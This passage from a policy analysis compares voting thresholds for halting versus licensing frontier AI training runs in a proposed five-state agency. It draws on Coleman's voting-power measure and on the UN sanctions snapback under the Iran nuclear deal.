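Eighteen months is fast for a treaty but slow for frontier AI. At the rate Ho and colleagues cite, the computing power needed for a given capability would fall by about four-fifths in that time. Objection periods for compute limits would therefore have to be much shorter, perhaps 30 days. This would make the shortage of experts worse, but an independent office could reduce the problem by warning small states about amendments likely to harm them.

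#### Different thresholds for halting and permitting

The last method makes it easier to stop an activity than to allow it. Leech illustrates Coleman's measure with the extreme case, a fire alarm that any member can set off alone. In a body of five, 31 of the 32 possible combinations of votes would set it off.

The Security Council wrote a rule of this kind into the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. Any state in the deal could report a serious breach, and 30 days later the UN's earlier sanctions would return unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. That vote needed nine members in favour and no veto. In August 2025 France, Germany and the United Kingdom reported a breach. Only four of the Council's 15 members voted to keep the sanctions lifted, and the sanctions returned in September.

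Russia and China lost influence under this rule because the veto each could have used against new sanctions could not stop the old ones from returning. Germany, which has no permanent seat, gained the same power as France and the United Kingdom to start the process. But Iran, Russia and China refused to recognise the result, which shows that a quick procedure doesn't guarantee that the states it overrides will comply.

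Suppose any two states in the five-state agency could halt a run for 30 days, while a licence still needed 51 weighted votes from at least three states. Of the 32 possible combinations of states voting in favour, 26 would produce a halt but only 12 would grant a licence. The developer's host state would lose the most, since rivals could misuse halts to slow its companies down, as they could with requests for review. Coleman lists both false alarms and water pollution among the nuisances that a group finds hard to restrain.

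Independent reviewers could end a halt early if they found no specific danger, and the agency could suspend a state's right to ask for halts after two baseless requests. The host would then lose at most a few weeks of training to each false alarm. C would no longer need A's or B's permission to have a dangerous run stopped long enough to be examined.
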